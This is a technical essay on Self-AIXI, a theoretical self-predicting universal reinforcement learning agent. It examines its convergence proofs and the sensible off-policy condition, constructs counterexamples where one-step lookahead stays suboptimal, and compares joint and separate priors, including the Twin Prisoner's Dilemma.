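With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.05, the denominator is 0.055, so the shortfall can be up to about 18 times the gain. To guarantee a shortfall below 0.01, the gain must be below 0.00055. The factor is 10 at α = 0 and 100 at α = 0.1. Once α reaches 1/9 (about 0.11), the bound no longer applies, because the shortfall at each step could be due to an equal or larger one at the next step, forever.

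The condition on α is stricter for a more patient agent, because that agent can lose more if its self-model's policy is poor after a deviation. For γ = 0.99, α must be below about 0.0101. The factor is 198 at α = 0.005 and 10,000 at α = 0.01.

Theorem 16 combines the two lemmas. If π_S is in P and the condition holds, β can be as small as we like for large enough t, so the agent's expected shortfall V*_ξ − V^{π_S}_ξ tends to zero. The recursion also gives a bound that is not stated in the theorem. Because the gains have a finite total, the total expected shortfall from t_0 onwards is at most ln(1/ω) / (1 − γ(1+α)). For the 10,000-bit program with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.05, this bound is about 126,000, so the expected shortfall can exceed 0.1 on at most about 1.26 million steps after t_0.

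### Two repairs

One step in the published proof of Theorem 16 is false as written. It equates V^{π_S}_ξ(h), the value of choosing the best action at every step, with max_a Q^ζ_ξ(h, a), the value of choosing the best action once and then following ζ. In the example where left gives a reward of 1, the first value is 1 at the start and the second is 0.85.

The policy improvement theorem gives the correct relation, which is "at least" rather than "equals". The plan to take the best action now and then follow ζ has value max_a Q^ζ_ξ(h, a). Replacing ζ's choice at the next history with the action of highest value can't lower the plan's value, and neither can doing the same one history later. Repeating this forever turns the plan into π_S, and discounting makes changes in the distant future matter less and less, so V^{π_S}_ξ(h) ≥ max_a Q^ζ_ξ(h, a).

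The proof still works with this inequality. It requires an upper bound on the gain, and V^{π_S}_ξ − V^ζ_ξ is still one, though looser than the equation implied. It also requires the agent's value to lie between the value of ζ and the optimum, which policy improvement guarantees. The argument from ζ's next-action forecasts doesn't use the disputed step.

The other repair is needed because Lemma 15 refers to only one policy, which both produces the histories and has the shortfall. The proof of Theorem 16 applies the lemma to two policies, with π_S producing the histories and ζ having the shortfall. The lemma's derivation works just as well for two policies, since every line except the last holds for each history separately, but the sensible off-policy condition must also be restated for two.

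Catt and colleagues assume that "π_S is sensible off-policy", which they define in terms of the shortfall of π_S. The proof instead needs the condition given above on the shortfall of ζ. The two shortfalls converge on-policy, but the agent may have no evidence to bring ζ close to π_S after an action it never takes. The assumption as written is too weak for the theorem, because the agent may pass up a good opening move that ζ would follow badly, even if π_S would follow it well. Meulemans and colleagues state the condition in the form the proof needs, using the shortfall of the self-model and the histories of the actual policy.

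### From believed value to reward in the true environment

Theorem 16 is about histories from ξ, but the percepts actually come from some μ. Lemma 17 uses dominance to show that if μ is in M, the expected shortfall under μ is at most 1/w(μ) times that under ξ. Together with Theorem 16, this gives Theorem 18, which Catt and colleagues call their main theorem: for every μ in M, the agent's expected shortfall from V*_ξ tends to zero on histories from μ.

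The factor doesn't affect the limit, but it makes any estimate of the convergence speed useless. If μ has a weight of 2^−100, the factor is about 1.3 × 10^30. It comes from the averaging in the sensible off-policy condition, which could hold under ξ while failing badly in an environment with very little weight. If we assumed the condition for histories from μ, the factor would disappear, since the bound on the total gain holds in every environment. Theorem 18 also wouldn't need μ to be in M.

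Corollary 19 restates the theorem in terms of Legg–Hutter intelligence, which is a policy's average value over the environments in M, weighted by their plausibility. With the current posterior weights, this average is V^π_ξ(h), so the corollary adds no new mathematics. It supports the claim that Self-AIXI's intelligence becomes maximal on the histories it produces. It doesn't show that Self-AIXI starts out as intelligent as AIXI, and ζ may be a poor guide early on.

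Theorem 18 still measures value by the agent's beliefs. To compare actual rewards, Theorem 21 splits the difference between AIXI's value and Self-AIXI's value in μ into three:

- the error in ξ's estimate of the value of π*_ξ
- the difference between the two policies' values in ξ
- the error in ξ's estimate of the value of π_S

The difference in ξ tends to zero by Theorem 18. The error about π_S tends to zero because μ is in M and the agent observes the results of its own policy. The error about π*_ξ tends to zero by the theorem's extra assumption that ξ's forecasts for that policy become accurate.

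A tie shows why the assumption is needed. Suppose that left gives a reward of 0.5 for as long as the agent keeps choosing it. From the first right onward, every step gives a reward of 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, whatever the agent does. Each environment has a weight of one half. Every policy is then worth exactly 0.5 in ξ at the start, and all shortfalls are zero after every history. If Self-AIXI breaks ties in favour of left and AIXI breaks them in favour of right, Self-AIXI receives 0.5 forever and learns nothing about right, while AIXI receives either 1 or 0 at every step. Theorem 18 holds here, yet the two agents' rewards differ by 0.5 forever, because ξ's forecast of what would happen after a right never improves.

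Catt and colleagues state the extra assumption in Theorem 21 but omit it from their summary of results at the start of the section, where the theorem appears to hold for all μ.

Even with this assumption, the theorem guarantees only that Self-AIXI will match AIXI, which may earn much less than the best policy for μ. For example, the agent in an earlier section that never tried right, and so earned 0.6 instead of 1, was Bayes-optimal. Catt and colleagues chose this standard deliberately. They point out that AIXI doesn't satisfy the usual stronger criteria, which require a policy to approach the true optimum. They also cite a proof that agents that do satisfy those criteria are certain to die eventually, because they never stop exploring.

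### Reaching the true optimum

Theorem 22 does concern the true optimum. It is the counterpart of Hutter's result that AIXI is self-optimizing whenever any policy is. For histories produced by some policy π in μ, the theorem assumes that P contains a sequence of policies π_1, π_2, … whose values approach the optimum in every environment in M. It also assumes that

V^ζ_ξ(h) ≥ V^{π_t}_ξ(h) − ε_t

after every history, where t is the current step and ε_t tends to zero. It concludes that the value of π_S in μ approaches V*_μ on those histories. If we take π to be π_S itself and the assumptions hold for every μ in M, then Self-AIXI approaches the true optimum throughout the class.

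The proof starts from the agent's shortfall in μ, multiplied by the posterior weight of μ. This product is at most the weighted sum of the agent's shortfalls in all the environments, because no shortfall is negative. By policy improvement, replacing π_S with ζ cannot lower the sum. By the assumption about ζ, then replacing ζ with π_t lowers it by at most ε_t. The remaining sum is the weighted shortfall of π_t, which tends to zero. The posterior weight of μ doesn't tend to zero when the percepts come from μ, so the agent's shortfall in μ must tend to zero.

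This argument uses neither Lemma 14 nor the sensible off-policy condition. It also works for an agent that draws its actions from ζ without optimising. Starting with the shortfall of ζ instead of π_S skips the policy improvement step and gives the same conclusion. The theorem therefore assumes a self-model that is already good enough to act on, and convergence doesn't require the agent's one-step choices.

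There is little reason to expect a Bayesian mixture of policies to meet this assumption. Evidence moves ζ towards policies that match the agent's past actions, whether or not those actions worked. If the agent has behaved badly for a thousand steps, a policy in P that would now behave well gains weight only if it predicted those thousand steps. The proof needs the assumption only on the histories that π and μ produce, but it must hold there before the agent's own improvement has had any effect.

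The requirement on M is also strict. Catt and colleagues mention ergodic Markov environments, in which no action permanently cuts the agent off from any state, as a class with self-optimizing policies. But they concede that there may not yet be any widely recognised classes of this kind for geometric discounting (constant γ), which their definition of value uses.

### What is known about the sensible off-policy condition

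The main convergence results, Theorems 16, 18 and 21, all depend on the sensible off-policy condition. Catt and colleagues call this condition plausible and conjecture, but do not prove, that it holds for π_S apart from some exotic choices of M. They list the assumption that π_S is in P as a limitation, but do not list the sensible off-policy condition.

The shortfall is large where good behaviour is still possible but ζ doesn't predict it. An action that leads into a trap with no reward and no way out creates no shortfall, because the optimal policy does no better there than ζ. The condition therefore doesn't require the agent to avoid serious mistakes, but it does require ζ to be almost as good a guide after the agent's worst deviation as on the agent's usual path.

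The condition, in the form the proof needs, fails even in the example where left always gives a reward of 1 and right gives 0. Suppose the agent has gone left nine times. If it goes left again, "fair coin" has a weight of 1/1025 and the shortfall is about 0.0005. If it goes right, "always left" is ruled out and the shortfall is 0.5, about a thousand times larger. With γ = 0.9, the condition allows a ratio of at most 1.11. It fails even though the agent has been optimal since its first step, its policy is in P, and M contains a single very simple environment. Other classes will have the same problem if a single wrong move makes ζ predict many more.

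The proof only needs a weaker condition. Let a* be an action that is optimal when later choices are optimal too. The best action value under ζ is at least Q^ζ_ξ(h, a*), so the bracket in the formula for Δ is at most Q*_ξ(h, a*) − Q^ζ_ξ(h, a*). We can therefore replace the shortfall after the worst action with the shortfall after a* and leave the rest of the proof unchanged. In the example, a* is the action "left", which the agent takes anyway, so the weaker condition holds with α = 0.

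More generally, the weaker condition can fail only at times when the agent sometimes passes up the optimal action. Weakening the condition removes the harmless violations but leaves the serious ones, in which the agent rejects the optimal action because ζ predicts a poor continuation. Someone would still have to prove that these serious violations don't happen, or happen too rarely to matter.

Wyeth and colleagues built a class that contains π_S, but they explicitly leave this condition aside. They call it technical and slightly unnatural, and they write that nobody has shown it for any combination of policy and environment classes. This remark is fair for classes in which the agent has something to learn about itself, but there are trivial exceptions. If P contains only a policy that is Bayes-optimal after every history, all the shortfalls are zero and the condition holds. The reflective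 oracle supplies the missing premise of Lemma 14 but not that of Lemma 15, so Wyeth and colleagues say only that the earlier results "suggest" convergence.

Meulemans and colleagues also assume the condition instead of proving it. Their Theorem 4.31 concerns groups of agents that each plan a fixed number of steps ahead and use a self-model for the steps after that. Each agent uses a single mixture to predict both its actions and its percepts. The theorem's dominance assumptions play the same roles as having π_S in P and μ in M. Meulemans and colleagues conclude that, with probability tending to 1, every agent's policy becomes nearly optimal by its own beliefs, and those beliefs become nearly accurate about what the agent will do and observe.

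They describe proving the condition for particular classes as an open problem. They also report that the condition fails for Solomonoff mixtures, which, like AIXI's prior, favour simple hypotheses. Since their mixtures cover the agent and its environment jointly, the result doesn't automatically apply to Self-AIXI, which has separate priors for each. But it is a reason not to assume that any sufficiently rich class will satisfy the condition.

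Their Proposition 4.33 avoids the condition by letting the agents plan further ahead as time passes. An agent that plans k steps ahead relies on its self-model only for rewards beyond those steps, which can change an action's value by at most γ^k. Each choice therefore loses at most γ^k in value compared with the optimal one, and all later choices together lose at most γ^k / (1−γ). For γ = 0.9, a horizon of 66 steps keeps the total loss below 0.01, however bad the self-model is. The loss goes to zero if the horizon grows without limit and the errors in the agent's calculations shrink to zero.

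This guarantee comes from planning, so it requires the exponential search that Self-AIXI was meant to avoid. For an agent that looks only one step ahead, convergence still depends on what the self-model predicts after actions the agent has never tried.

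## How one-step lookahead can stay stuck below the optimum

A self-predicting agent can know its environment perfectly, have its own policy in P and predict its own actions better and better, yet forever earn far less than it could. The following example, which is not from the literature, uses only two decisions and three policies.

### An agent that expects to waste its chance

The agent starts at A, where "stay" gives a reward of 0.5 and leaves it at A, while "go" gives 0 and moves it to B. At B it makes one final choice between "claim", which gives a reward of 1 at that step and every later one, and "waste", which gives 0 forever. The agent knows all of these rewards and transitions. With γ = 0.9, staying forever has a value of 0.5. Going and then claiming has a value of 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the optimal policy is to go immediately and then claim.

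P contains three policies:

- "Stay, would claim" never goes, but would claim if it ever found itself at B. Its prior weight is 0.5.
- "Sometimes go, then claim" goes with probability 0.01 at each step. Its weight is 0.15.
- "Sometimes go, then waste" also goes with probability 0.01 at each step. Its weight is 0.35.

The agent values going by predicting what it would do at B afterward. Going would rule out the first policy, which never goes. The other two policies give going the same probability, so their weights stay in the ratio 0.15 to 0.35. The agent therefore expects to claim with probability 0.3, and going looks worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. Staying looks worth about 0.49 (slightly less than 0.5 because ζ gives a small probability to going later), so the agent stays.

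The same calculation applies at every later step. Both policies that sometimes go assign probability 0.99 to staying at each step, so staying never changes the ratio between them, and the agent always estimates the value of going as 0.27. The agent therefore stays forever and earns 0.5, which is 0.4 less than the optimum.

But the agent is wrong about what it would do at B. It would claim, because claiming has a value of 1 there and wasting has a value of 0. Its actual policy is therefore "stay, would claim", which is in P with a weight of one half. The mixture ζ gives staying a probability of 0.995 at the start, and this probability tends to 1. The agent's only bad forecast is about what happens after a move it never makes. Its pessimism about its own later actions is self-confirming, because it avoids the opportunity it expects to waste and so never finds out that it wouldn't waste it.

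The convergence proof fails here at Lemma 15. The one-step gain is only 0.001 at the start and shrinks to zero, while the shortfall (the optimal value minus the value of following ζ) stays at about 0.4. The shortfall is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 after going and about 0.4 after staying. The sensible off-policy condition requires the shortfall after going to be less than 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 times the shortfall after staying, but it is about 1.75 times. The weaker condition, which considers only the optimal action instead of the worst one, also fails because the optimal action is "go".

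The published condition is about π_S instead of ζ. That version holds here with α = 0, because π_S would claim at B and so has no shortfall after going. With π_S in P as well, all the published premises of Theorem 16 hold, but its conclusion is false.

One step of lookahead would be enough if the agent knew its actual policy. Going and then following "stay, would claim" is worth 0.9, so the agent would see that it should go.

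### The same policies with different weights

Suppose we add a fourth policy, "go, then claim", which always goes at the first step. We take its weight from "stay, would claim" and leave the other two weights alone. With a weight of 0.01, the probability that the agent claims after going is

(0.01 + 0.15 × 0.01) / (0.01 + 0.15 × 0.01 + 0.35 × 0.01) = 0.0115 / 0.015 = 0.767

so going is worth 0.9 × 0.767 = 0.69. A small weight has a large effect because the new policy was certain to go, while the other two were 99 per cent likely to stay. With a weight of 0.001, the probability is 0.0025 / 0.006 = 0.417.

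| Weight of "go, then claim" | Predicted chance of claiming after going | Value of going | What the agent does | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.27 | stays forever | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.417 | 0.375 | stays forever | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.767 | 0.69 | goes, then claims | 0.9 |

The agent switches between staying and going when its weight on "go, then claim" is about 0.0027. Below that weight, it stays. Its first stay rules out "go, then claim", so the value of going falls back to 0.27 permanently.

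The last two rows use the same four policies. In both, P contains an optimal policy, which is how Wyeth and Hutter describe the requirement, and it also contains the policy the agent actually follows. Yet one agent is optimal and the other loses 0.4, so having these policies in P isn't enough to make Self-AIXI optimal. It does guarantee that ζ learns what the agent does on the path it takes. Off that path, ζ's predictions depend on the relative weights of policies that the agent's own history may never distinguish.

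A prior that favours short programs doesn't remove this dependence. Suppose only two of the policies that might go have significant weight, and their programs differ only in what they do at B. If the program that claims is one bit shorter, it has twice the weight of the other, so going is worth 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6 and the agent goes. If it is one bit longer, going is worth 0.3 and the agent stays. The choice of programming language can easily change a program's length by more than a bit.

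The agent also fails partly because it treats its action as evidence. Wyeth and colleagues note that without this update, Self-AIXI would be a kind of one-step causal decision theorist, which judges an action only by what it causes. In the original example, such an agent would keep the weight on "stay, would claim" when it considered going. It would expect to claim with probability 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65, value going at 0.585, and go. But dropping the update does not always prevent the failure. If P contained only "stay, would claim" with a weight of 0.1 and "stay, would waste" with a weight of 0.9, the causal agent would value going at 0.09. It would stay forever, because staying cannot distinguish the two policies.

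### AIXI's failure to explore is a different problem

AIXI would go straight to B and claim, since it optimises both choices together. Its weakness is that it can do badly in unknown environments. In an earlier example, an agent got a reward of 0.6 a step from going left and never tried right, which might have given 1. That agent acted optimally given its beliefs, and lost reward only because those beliefs were wrong about the environment. In the example with A and B, the agent knows the environment but still acts suboptimally by its own beliefs about how much reward each sequence of actions would give.

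AIXI's weakness is hard to avoid for any agent that never acts at random. Kim and Lee cite a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter on very general classes of environments. For any ε below 1/4, no deterministic policy, including AIXI, is guaranteed to eventually come within ε of the true optimum in every environment in such a class.

Self-AIXI can suffer from both problems, and pessimism about its own future actions makes it explore less than AIXI. In the earlier example with γ = 0.99, AIXI tries right because that is worth 0.614. Suppose instead that ζ predicts Self-AIXI will return to left whatever reward right gives. Then trying right is worth 0.01 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.5945, and Self-AIXI keeps going left. An experiment is worth doing only if its result will change later actions, and Self-AIXI relies on ζ to predict those actions.

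*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter, 2015) shows how badly AIXI itself can do with an unfortunate prior. For any computable policy, such as doing nothing, Leike and Hutter construct what they call a dogmatic prior. It puts most of its weight on an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward forever after the first deviation. If this environment has 95 per cent of the weight, deviating is worth at most 0.05, so AIXI follows the policy for as long as it expects more than that from doing so. It never sees evidence against this environment, because while it follows the policy, the environment predicts the same percepts as the rest of the mixture. The prior still gives every computable environment a positive weight, so the true environment is in the class.

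The agent at A holds a dogma about itself. It too avoids a deviation because of what it believes would follow, and so gets no evidence that could change that belief. In both cases, the agent would still deviate if the habitual reward were low enough. The agent at A, for instance, would go if staying gave a reward of 0.2, because it expects going to be worth 0.27.

AIXI can't refute its dogma by reasoning alone, because an environment that punishes deviations is possible. It would have to deviate and risk the punishment. The agent at A, however, could refute its dogma without leaving A, by calculating what it would do at B.

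### Looking further ahead

Meulemans and colleagues define a k-step planner, which optimises its next k actions and relies on its self-model after that. Self-AIXI is the case k = 1. A two-step planner at A would consider going and then taking the better action at B. Whatever the weights in its prior, it would value going at 0.9 and choose to go.

For any fixed k, however, there is an environment in which the k-step planner gets stuck. The paper's appendix gives an example with two actions, up and down. Each up pays R as long as the agent has never gone down. Going down pays nothing for the first k steps, then 1 per step for as long as the agent keeps going down. Always going down from the start is therefore worth γ^k.

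Suppose the self-model predicts that the agent will switch back to up after its k planned downs. The planned downs give no reward, and neither does the first up after them. The plan is then worth at most γ^(k+1), even if every later step gives a reward of 1. So if R lies between γ^(k+1) and γ^k, the planner always goes up, while the optimal policy always goes down. For k = 1 and γ = 0.9, this happens when R is between 0.81 and 0.9.

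The stuck planner earns R forever, while the optimal policy's return tends to 1. This comparison overstates the failure by the agent's own standard, because it ignores the unrewarded steps the optimal policy must take first. For k = 10, R must lie between 0.314 and 0.349. From the stuck planner's position, switching is worth 0.349, so its discounted loss is at most 0.035. A longer lookahead still reduces the largest possible loss in these environments, but no fixed k reduces it to zero.

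Meulemans and colleagues then design a programming language in which a universal prior produces such a self-model. The language assigns its shortest codes to copies of a program that contains both the policy "always up" and the environment just described. The first copy has a one-bit code, the second a two-bit code, and so on, so nine copies together have at least 99.8 per cent of the prior weight.

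This is not enough, because a single down refutes "always up" and the planner still needs a forecast of what comes next. The language therefore also gives every other program a modified counterpart with a much shorter code, at least eight bits shorter for nine copies. These counterparts keep the forecast close to "up" even after k downs. A k-step planner using the resulting universal prior never stops going up.

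The construction uses separate mixtures for policies and environments, as Self-AIXI does, so with k = 1 it applies directly to Self-AIXI. It works whichever oracle the programs consult, so a reflective oracle does not prevent the failure. It rules out a proof that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI's behaviour under every universal prior. But the language is as contrived as the one behind a dogmatic prior, and the construction does not show how often the failure would occur with an ordinary language.

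A planner can escape every such trap if its lookahead grows without limit over time, but it must then do the search that self-prediction was supposed to replace.

### Thompson sampling and random actions

Thompson sampling addresses AIXI's problem. The agent draws an environment at random from its beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one. Wyeth and colleagues have the agent keep each draw for one effective horizon, the number of steps after which only a small fraction of the discount weight remains. An agent that assigns a probability of 0.05 to the environment where going right gives a reward of 1 would draw that environment about once in 20 draws, and would then go right.

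This is enough for asymptotic optimality in mean, which requires the expected shortfall from the true optimum to tend to zero in every environment in the class. Bayes-optimal agents don't meet even a weak version of this standard in very general classes.

Thompson sampling, a way to explore an unknown environment, would also help the agent at A overcome self-confirming pessimism, but only by going back to planning. There is only one environment to draw, so the agent would follow the optimal policy for it. Finding that policy requires planning over the whole horizon, so the agent would no longer rely on a self-model.

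Kim and Lee keep the self-model and add random actions. With probability 1−τ, their ε-greedy Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest value, and otherwise it picks an action uniformly at random. They first prove their result for AIQI, a relative of Self-AIXI that predicts returns directly, and say the proof carries over almost word for word. They assume that the true environment is in M and the exploring policy is in P, but they don't need the sensible off-policy condition.

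When the agent sometimes acts at random, no action is permanently off-policy. If there are two actions and τ = 0.02, the agent takes each with probability at least 0.01. Any error in ζ's forecast of what follows an action therefore contributes at least 0.01 times its size to the error in ζ's forecast of the agent's actual future. The error in the forecast of the actual future goes to zero by the merging theorem, so the error in the forecast after each action must too. The proof applies this argument to sequences of several unusual actions, and the possible error grows by a factor of 100 with each one. This growth doesn't matter in the limit, but it suggests that the agent may take extremely long to learn what it would do after many unusual actions in a row.

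At A, this agent goes by accident after 100 steps on average. It then claims with probability 0.99 and earns 1 forever. With probability 0.01, a second random action makes it waste its chance and earn nothing forever. This doesn't count as a failure to converge, because no policy could do better from then on.

Exploration also leaves a permanent shortfall. The terms in Kim and Lee's proof that don't vanish add up to at most 2τ/(1−γ), or 20τ for γ = 0.9. Guaranteeing an eventual shortfall below 0.01 requires τ below 0.0005, and the agent at A would then wait about 4,000 steps on average before it first went. But the guarantee is about the true optimum in the agent's actual environment, so random actions address both AIXI's failure to explore and self-confirming pessimism.

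### A bonus for empowerment

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, claim that Self-AIXI already contains a drive to explore. Empowerment measures how much control an agent has over its future, as the largest amount of information that its choice of actions can carry about what happens next. They have the agent choose the action with the highest value of

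Q^ζ_ξ(h, a) − λ ln( π*(a | h) / ζ(a | h) )

where π* is the optimal policy and λ sets the strength of the added term. They interpret this term as part of a variational approximation to empowerment, and they argue that it nudges ζ towards π* and keeps the agent from getting stuck.

The formula does the opposite if λ is positive. An action that is likely under π* but unlikely under ζ has a large ratio, so the formula penalises it. At A, the optimal policy always goes, and ζ gives going a probability of 0.005, so the penalty for going is λ ln(1/0.005) = 5.3λ. The optimal policy never stays, so the ratio for staying is zero and its bonus is infinite.

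Hayashi and Takahashi also use a softened optimal policy, which gives each action a probability proportional to the exponential of its optimal value. These values are 0.9 for going and 0.86 for staying, so the softened policy goes with probability 0.51. The added term is then a penalty of 4.6λ for going and a bonus of 0.7λ for staying. Their formula for the action values leaves out the update on the present action, so without the added term their agent would value going at 0.585 and go. The added term makes it stay if λ is above about 0.02.

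The appendix introduces λ as positive and later calls it negative. A negative λ would reward going, but the agent would have to know π* to calculate the reward. An agent that knew π* could follow it without a self-model or a bonus. Hayashi and Takahashi say the agent doesn't know π*, but they don't explain how it could estimate the term.

Their argument that the bonus does no harm in the long run relies on the original convergence theorem and its conditions. They conclude that the divergence between π* and ζ tends to zero. But the agent at A does not meet those conditions, and its divergence grows from 5.3 nats at the start to about 14.7 after 1,000 stays, because ζ assigns ever higher probability to staying. The paper reports no experiments testing the bonus.

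Rewarding empowerment itself, instead of this approximation, wouldn't help the agent at A either. From A, its next two actions can lead to four outcomes, which is two bits of control: it can stay twice, stay and then go, go and claim, or go and waste. At B only two outcomes remain, which is one bit, and after claiming the agent has no control left. A bonus for keeping options open would therefore give it another reason to stay at A.

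## Choosing separate or joint beliefs about oneself and the environment

The agent at A stays there partly because it treats going as evidence about what it would do at B. In Self-AIXI, an action can be evidence about the agent's own policy but never about the environment, because the agent's prior over policies is independent of its prior over environments. An agent with a joint prior over policies and environments can also treat its own actions as evidence about the environment.

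Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether an agent should treat its own action as evidence about its environment. In causal decision theory, the agent considers only what an action causes, while in evidential decision theory it evaluates an action by what it should expect on learning that it has taken it.

### Two formulas for the value of an action

Catt and colleagues give two formulas for Self-AIXI's action values, and the formulas fall on different sides of this dispute. Their definitions of the mixture policy and of the action value together imply

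Q^ζ_ξ(h, a) = Σ_π ω(π | h a) Q^π_ξ(h, a)

where ω(π | h a) is the weight of π after the agent has updated its self-model on the action. But a later lemma, and the equation that introduces Self-AIXI's action values, use the old weights ω(π | h) in place of ω(π | h a). The old weights are right for the value of a history, V^ζ_ξ(h), because at that point no policy has acted yet. They are wrong for the value of an action, because some policies were more likely than others to take it.

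The old weights give the one-step causal reasoner mentioned earlier, and the updated weights give a one-step evidential reasoner. Wyeth and colleagues say the causal formula is inconsistent with the rest of Catt and colleagues' paper.

A task with two moves shows the inconsistency. The agent gets a reward of 1 if its second move matches its first and 0 otherwise, without discounting. P contains "left twice" and "right twice", with equal weights. Both policies always match, so following ζ is worth 1. If the agent updates the weights after its first move, going left leaves only "left twice", so going left is also worth 1. If it keeps the old weights, it expects its second move to be left or right with equal probability, whatever its first move, so each first move is worth 0.5. The best action value is then lower than the value of following ζ, which the convergence proof assumes can't happen.

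The causal formula can also reduce the agent's reward. If the causal agent could stop before its first move and take a sure 0.6, it would do so, although it would have matched its first move and earned 1 if it had continued. At A, however, the causal formula does better because it makes the agent go. Neither formula is better in every case, because both depend on a self-model that may be wrong about moves the agent hasn't made.

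With either formula, Self-AIXI's action can't be evidence for one environment over another, because the environments in M take actions as inputs and don't assign probabilities to them.

### Joint AIXI and the copied action

An obvious way to remove this barrier is to apply universal prediction to the whole history, including actions. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. Each of its hypotheses is a program that alternately generates actions and percepts, and the mixture ξ_U gives simpler programs more weight. Joint AIXI predicts the next percept with ξ_U(e | h a), so a program that predicted the agent's past actions well also gains weight in predicting its percepts. The agent uses these predictions to plan all its later actions, as AIXI does.

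Self-AIXI's independence assumption is a special case of this setup. Suppose the joint prior gives each pair of a policy π and an environment ν the weight 2^(−K(π)) × 2^(−K(ν)). Wyeth and Hutter show that the policies then cancel out of the percept forecasts, which give any sequence the same probability as AIXI's forecasts, up to a constant factor.

An agent whose beliefs about itself and its environment are independent can learn about the environment even if it can't predict itself, because the bound on ξ's total prediction error holds whichever policy picks the actions. The corresponding bound for joint beliefs covers actions and percepts together, and it requires the process that generates both to be in the class. Joint AIXI doesn't meet this requirement, because it chooses its actions by maximising over ξ_U's forecasts, which makes its policy harder to compute than any of its hypotheses.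 Wyeth and Hutter therefore have no guarantee about the actions, so they consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

Their test case is a very simple environment in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 at each step and receives that number as its reward. If a 10-bit program describes this environment, the total prediction error about percepts with separate beliefs is at most 10 × ln 2, or 6.9 nats, for every possible sequence of actions. By Theorem 7, which rests on a 2011 result by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane, there is a sequence of actions for which the joint mixture's probability for the observed rewards tends to zero, so its total error is infinite.

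Normalisation partly fixes this. The programs in ξ_U may stop producing output, so the mixture's probabilities for the next symbol can sum to less than 1. Normalising divides each probability by that sum. By Theorem 11, the normalised mixture's probability for the correct percept tends to 1 in every deterministic environment in AIXI's class that never stops producing percepts, even if an adversary picks the actions.

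Together, the two theorems show what goes wrong without normalisation. The normalised forecast can approach 1 only if the probability of the wrong reward becomes negligible compared with that of the right one. So when the original mixture fails, it must be assigning the missing probability to the interaction ending. For example, it might give 0.6 to the right reward, 0.001 to the wrong one and 0.399 to no further output, which normalises to 0.998 for the right reward.

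The repair applies only to deterministic environments. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it extends to stochastic ones, but they leave the question open. The repair also gives no bound on the total error, so joint AIXI might learn far more slowly than AIXI.

There is also no proof that joint AIXI ever chooses the actions that cause the failure. In the copying environment, the harmful sequence has to be uncomputable, since otherwise the whole history would be computable and the mixture would learn it. If joint AIXI eventually settled on always choosing 1, its history would be computable and its forecasts would converge. To fail, it would have to keep returning to the action that earns nothing, in a pattern no program could reproduce. Nobody has ruled this out, though it seems odd behaviour for a reward-maximising agent. Wyeth and Hutter say they don't know whether joint AIXI learns to behave well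 in reasonable environments.

Wyeth and Hutter also describe a compromise that keeps the joint hypotheses but scores each one only by how well it predicted percepts, given the actions. The resulting mixture dominates both AIXI's percept forecasts and joint AIXI's, so it can't fail in the copying environment. One of its hypotheses is ξ_U, which treats actions as evidence and gains weight if doing so predicts percepts well. They describe the compromise as giving some weight to both evidential and causal decision theory but judging them by causal decision theory's standards.

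### Agents that belong to their universe

Meulemans and colleagues also use joint beliefs, but they choose a class that contains the agent. Each hypothesis λ, which they call a universe, gives a probability to every history, including the agent's actions. The mixture universe ρ averages over these universes. When the agent considers an action a, it multiplies the weight of each universe by λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h), then uses ρ with these new weights to forecast the percept. These forecasts are defined only if ρ gives every action a positive probability after every history. Including one universe in which everything is random is enough to ensure this.

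The true universe consists of the environment and the agent's policy, so changing the agent's prior may change the true universe by changing the policy. A reflective oracle solves this fixed-point problem too. If universes are programs that consult the oracle, then the agent's policy combined with any such environment is also one of these programs, so ρ dominates it. Meulemans and colleagues developed an alternative oracle, the reflective universal inductor, which is a universal mixture whose hypotheses can consult the mixture's own forecasts.

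With a grain of truth of this kind, Blackwell and Dubins's theorem applies to actions and percepts together, so the agent's forecasts of itself, its environment and any other agents there all become accurate along the history the agent produces. This is not guaranteed for Joint AIXI.

These agents can plan to any depth. An agent that plans all its later actions ignores its self-model when choosing, although its actions still change its beliefs about the universe. An agent that looks only one step ahead is Self-AIXI with joint beliefs.

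Meulemans and colleagues argue that a joint prior describes the world better because agents often resemble one another. Copies of one AI model and organisms that share genes have a common origin, and unrelated agents may find the same solution to the same problem. Similar agents have a shorter joint description. Suppose the agent and its opponent each run a 1,000-bit program. Describing two unrelated programs takes about 2,000 bits, while describing one program and adding "the opponent runs it too" might take 1,010. A joint simplicity prior therefore makes the copy about 2^990 times as probable as any particular unrelated opponent. With independent priors, the opponent's program takes 1,000 bits to describe whether or not it is the same as the agent's. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under a universal prior over universes, the policy is always informative about the environment to some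 extent.

### One round against an exact copy

Similarity changes the agent's decision in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, where the agent plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself and both move at the same time. With the payoffs used earlier, each player gets 0.75 if both cooperate and 0.25 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other player gets 0.

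A causal reasoner gives its copy some fixed probability p of cooperating. Cooperating is then worth 0.75p, and defecting is worth p + 0.25(1−p) = 0.75p + 0.25. Defecting is better by 0.25 for any p, so both copies defect and get 0.25 each. An evidential reasoner expects its copy to make the same choice it makes. Cooperating is then worth 0.75 and defecting is worth 0.25, so both copies cooperate and get 0.75 each.

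An evidential agent can cooperate without being certain that it faces a copy. Suppose it gives probability s to facing a copy and 1−s to facing an unrelated player, and neither action is evidence about which it faces. Cooperating gains 0.5 against a copy and loses 0.25 against an unrelated player, so the agent cooperates if s is above 1/3.

Self-AIXI defects because its action doesn't change its forecast of the percept. This is true with either formula for the action value, since they differ only in what the agent expects of itself. In a repeated game, however, Self-AIXI could in principle come to cooperate. To the agent, an opponent that always makes the same move as it does is another copy-the-action environment, and M contains that environment. If it gains enough weight, the agent will treat its own move as causing its opponent's. For an agent that cares only about the current round, the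 calculation is then the same as the evidential one.

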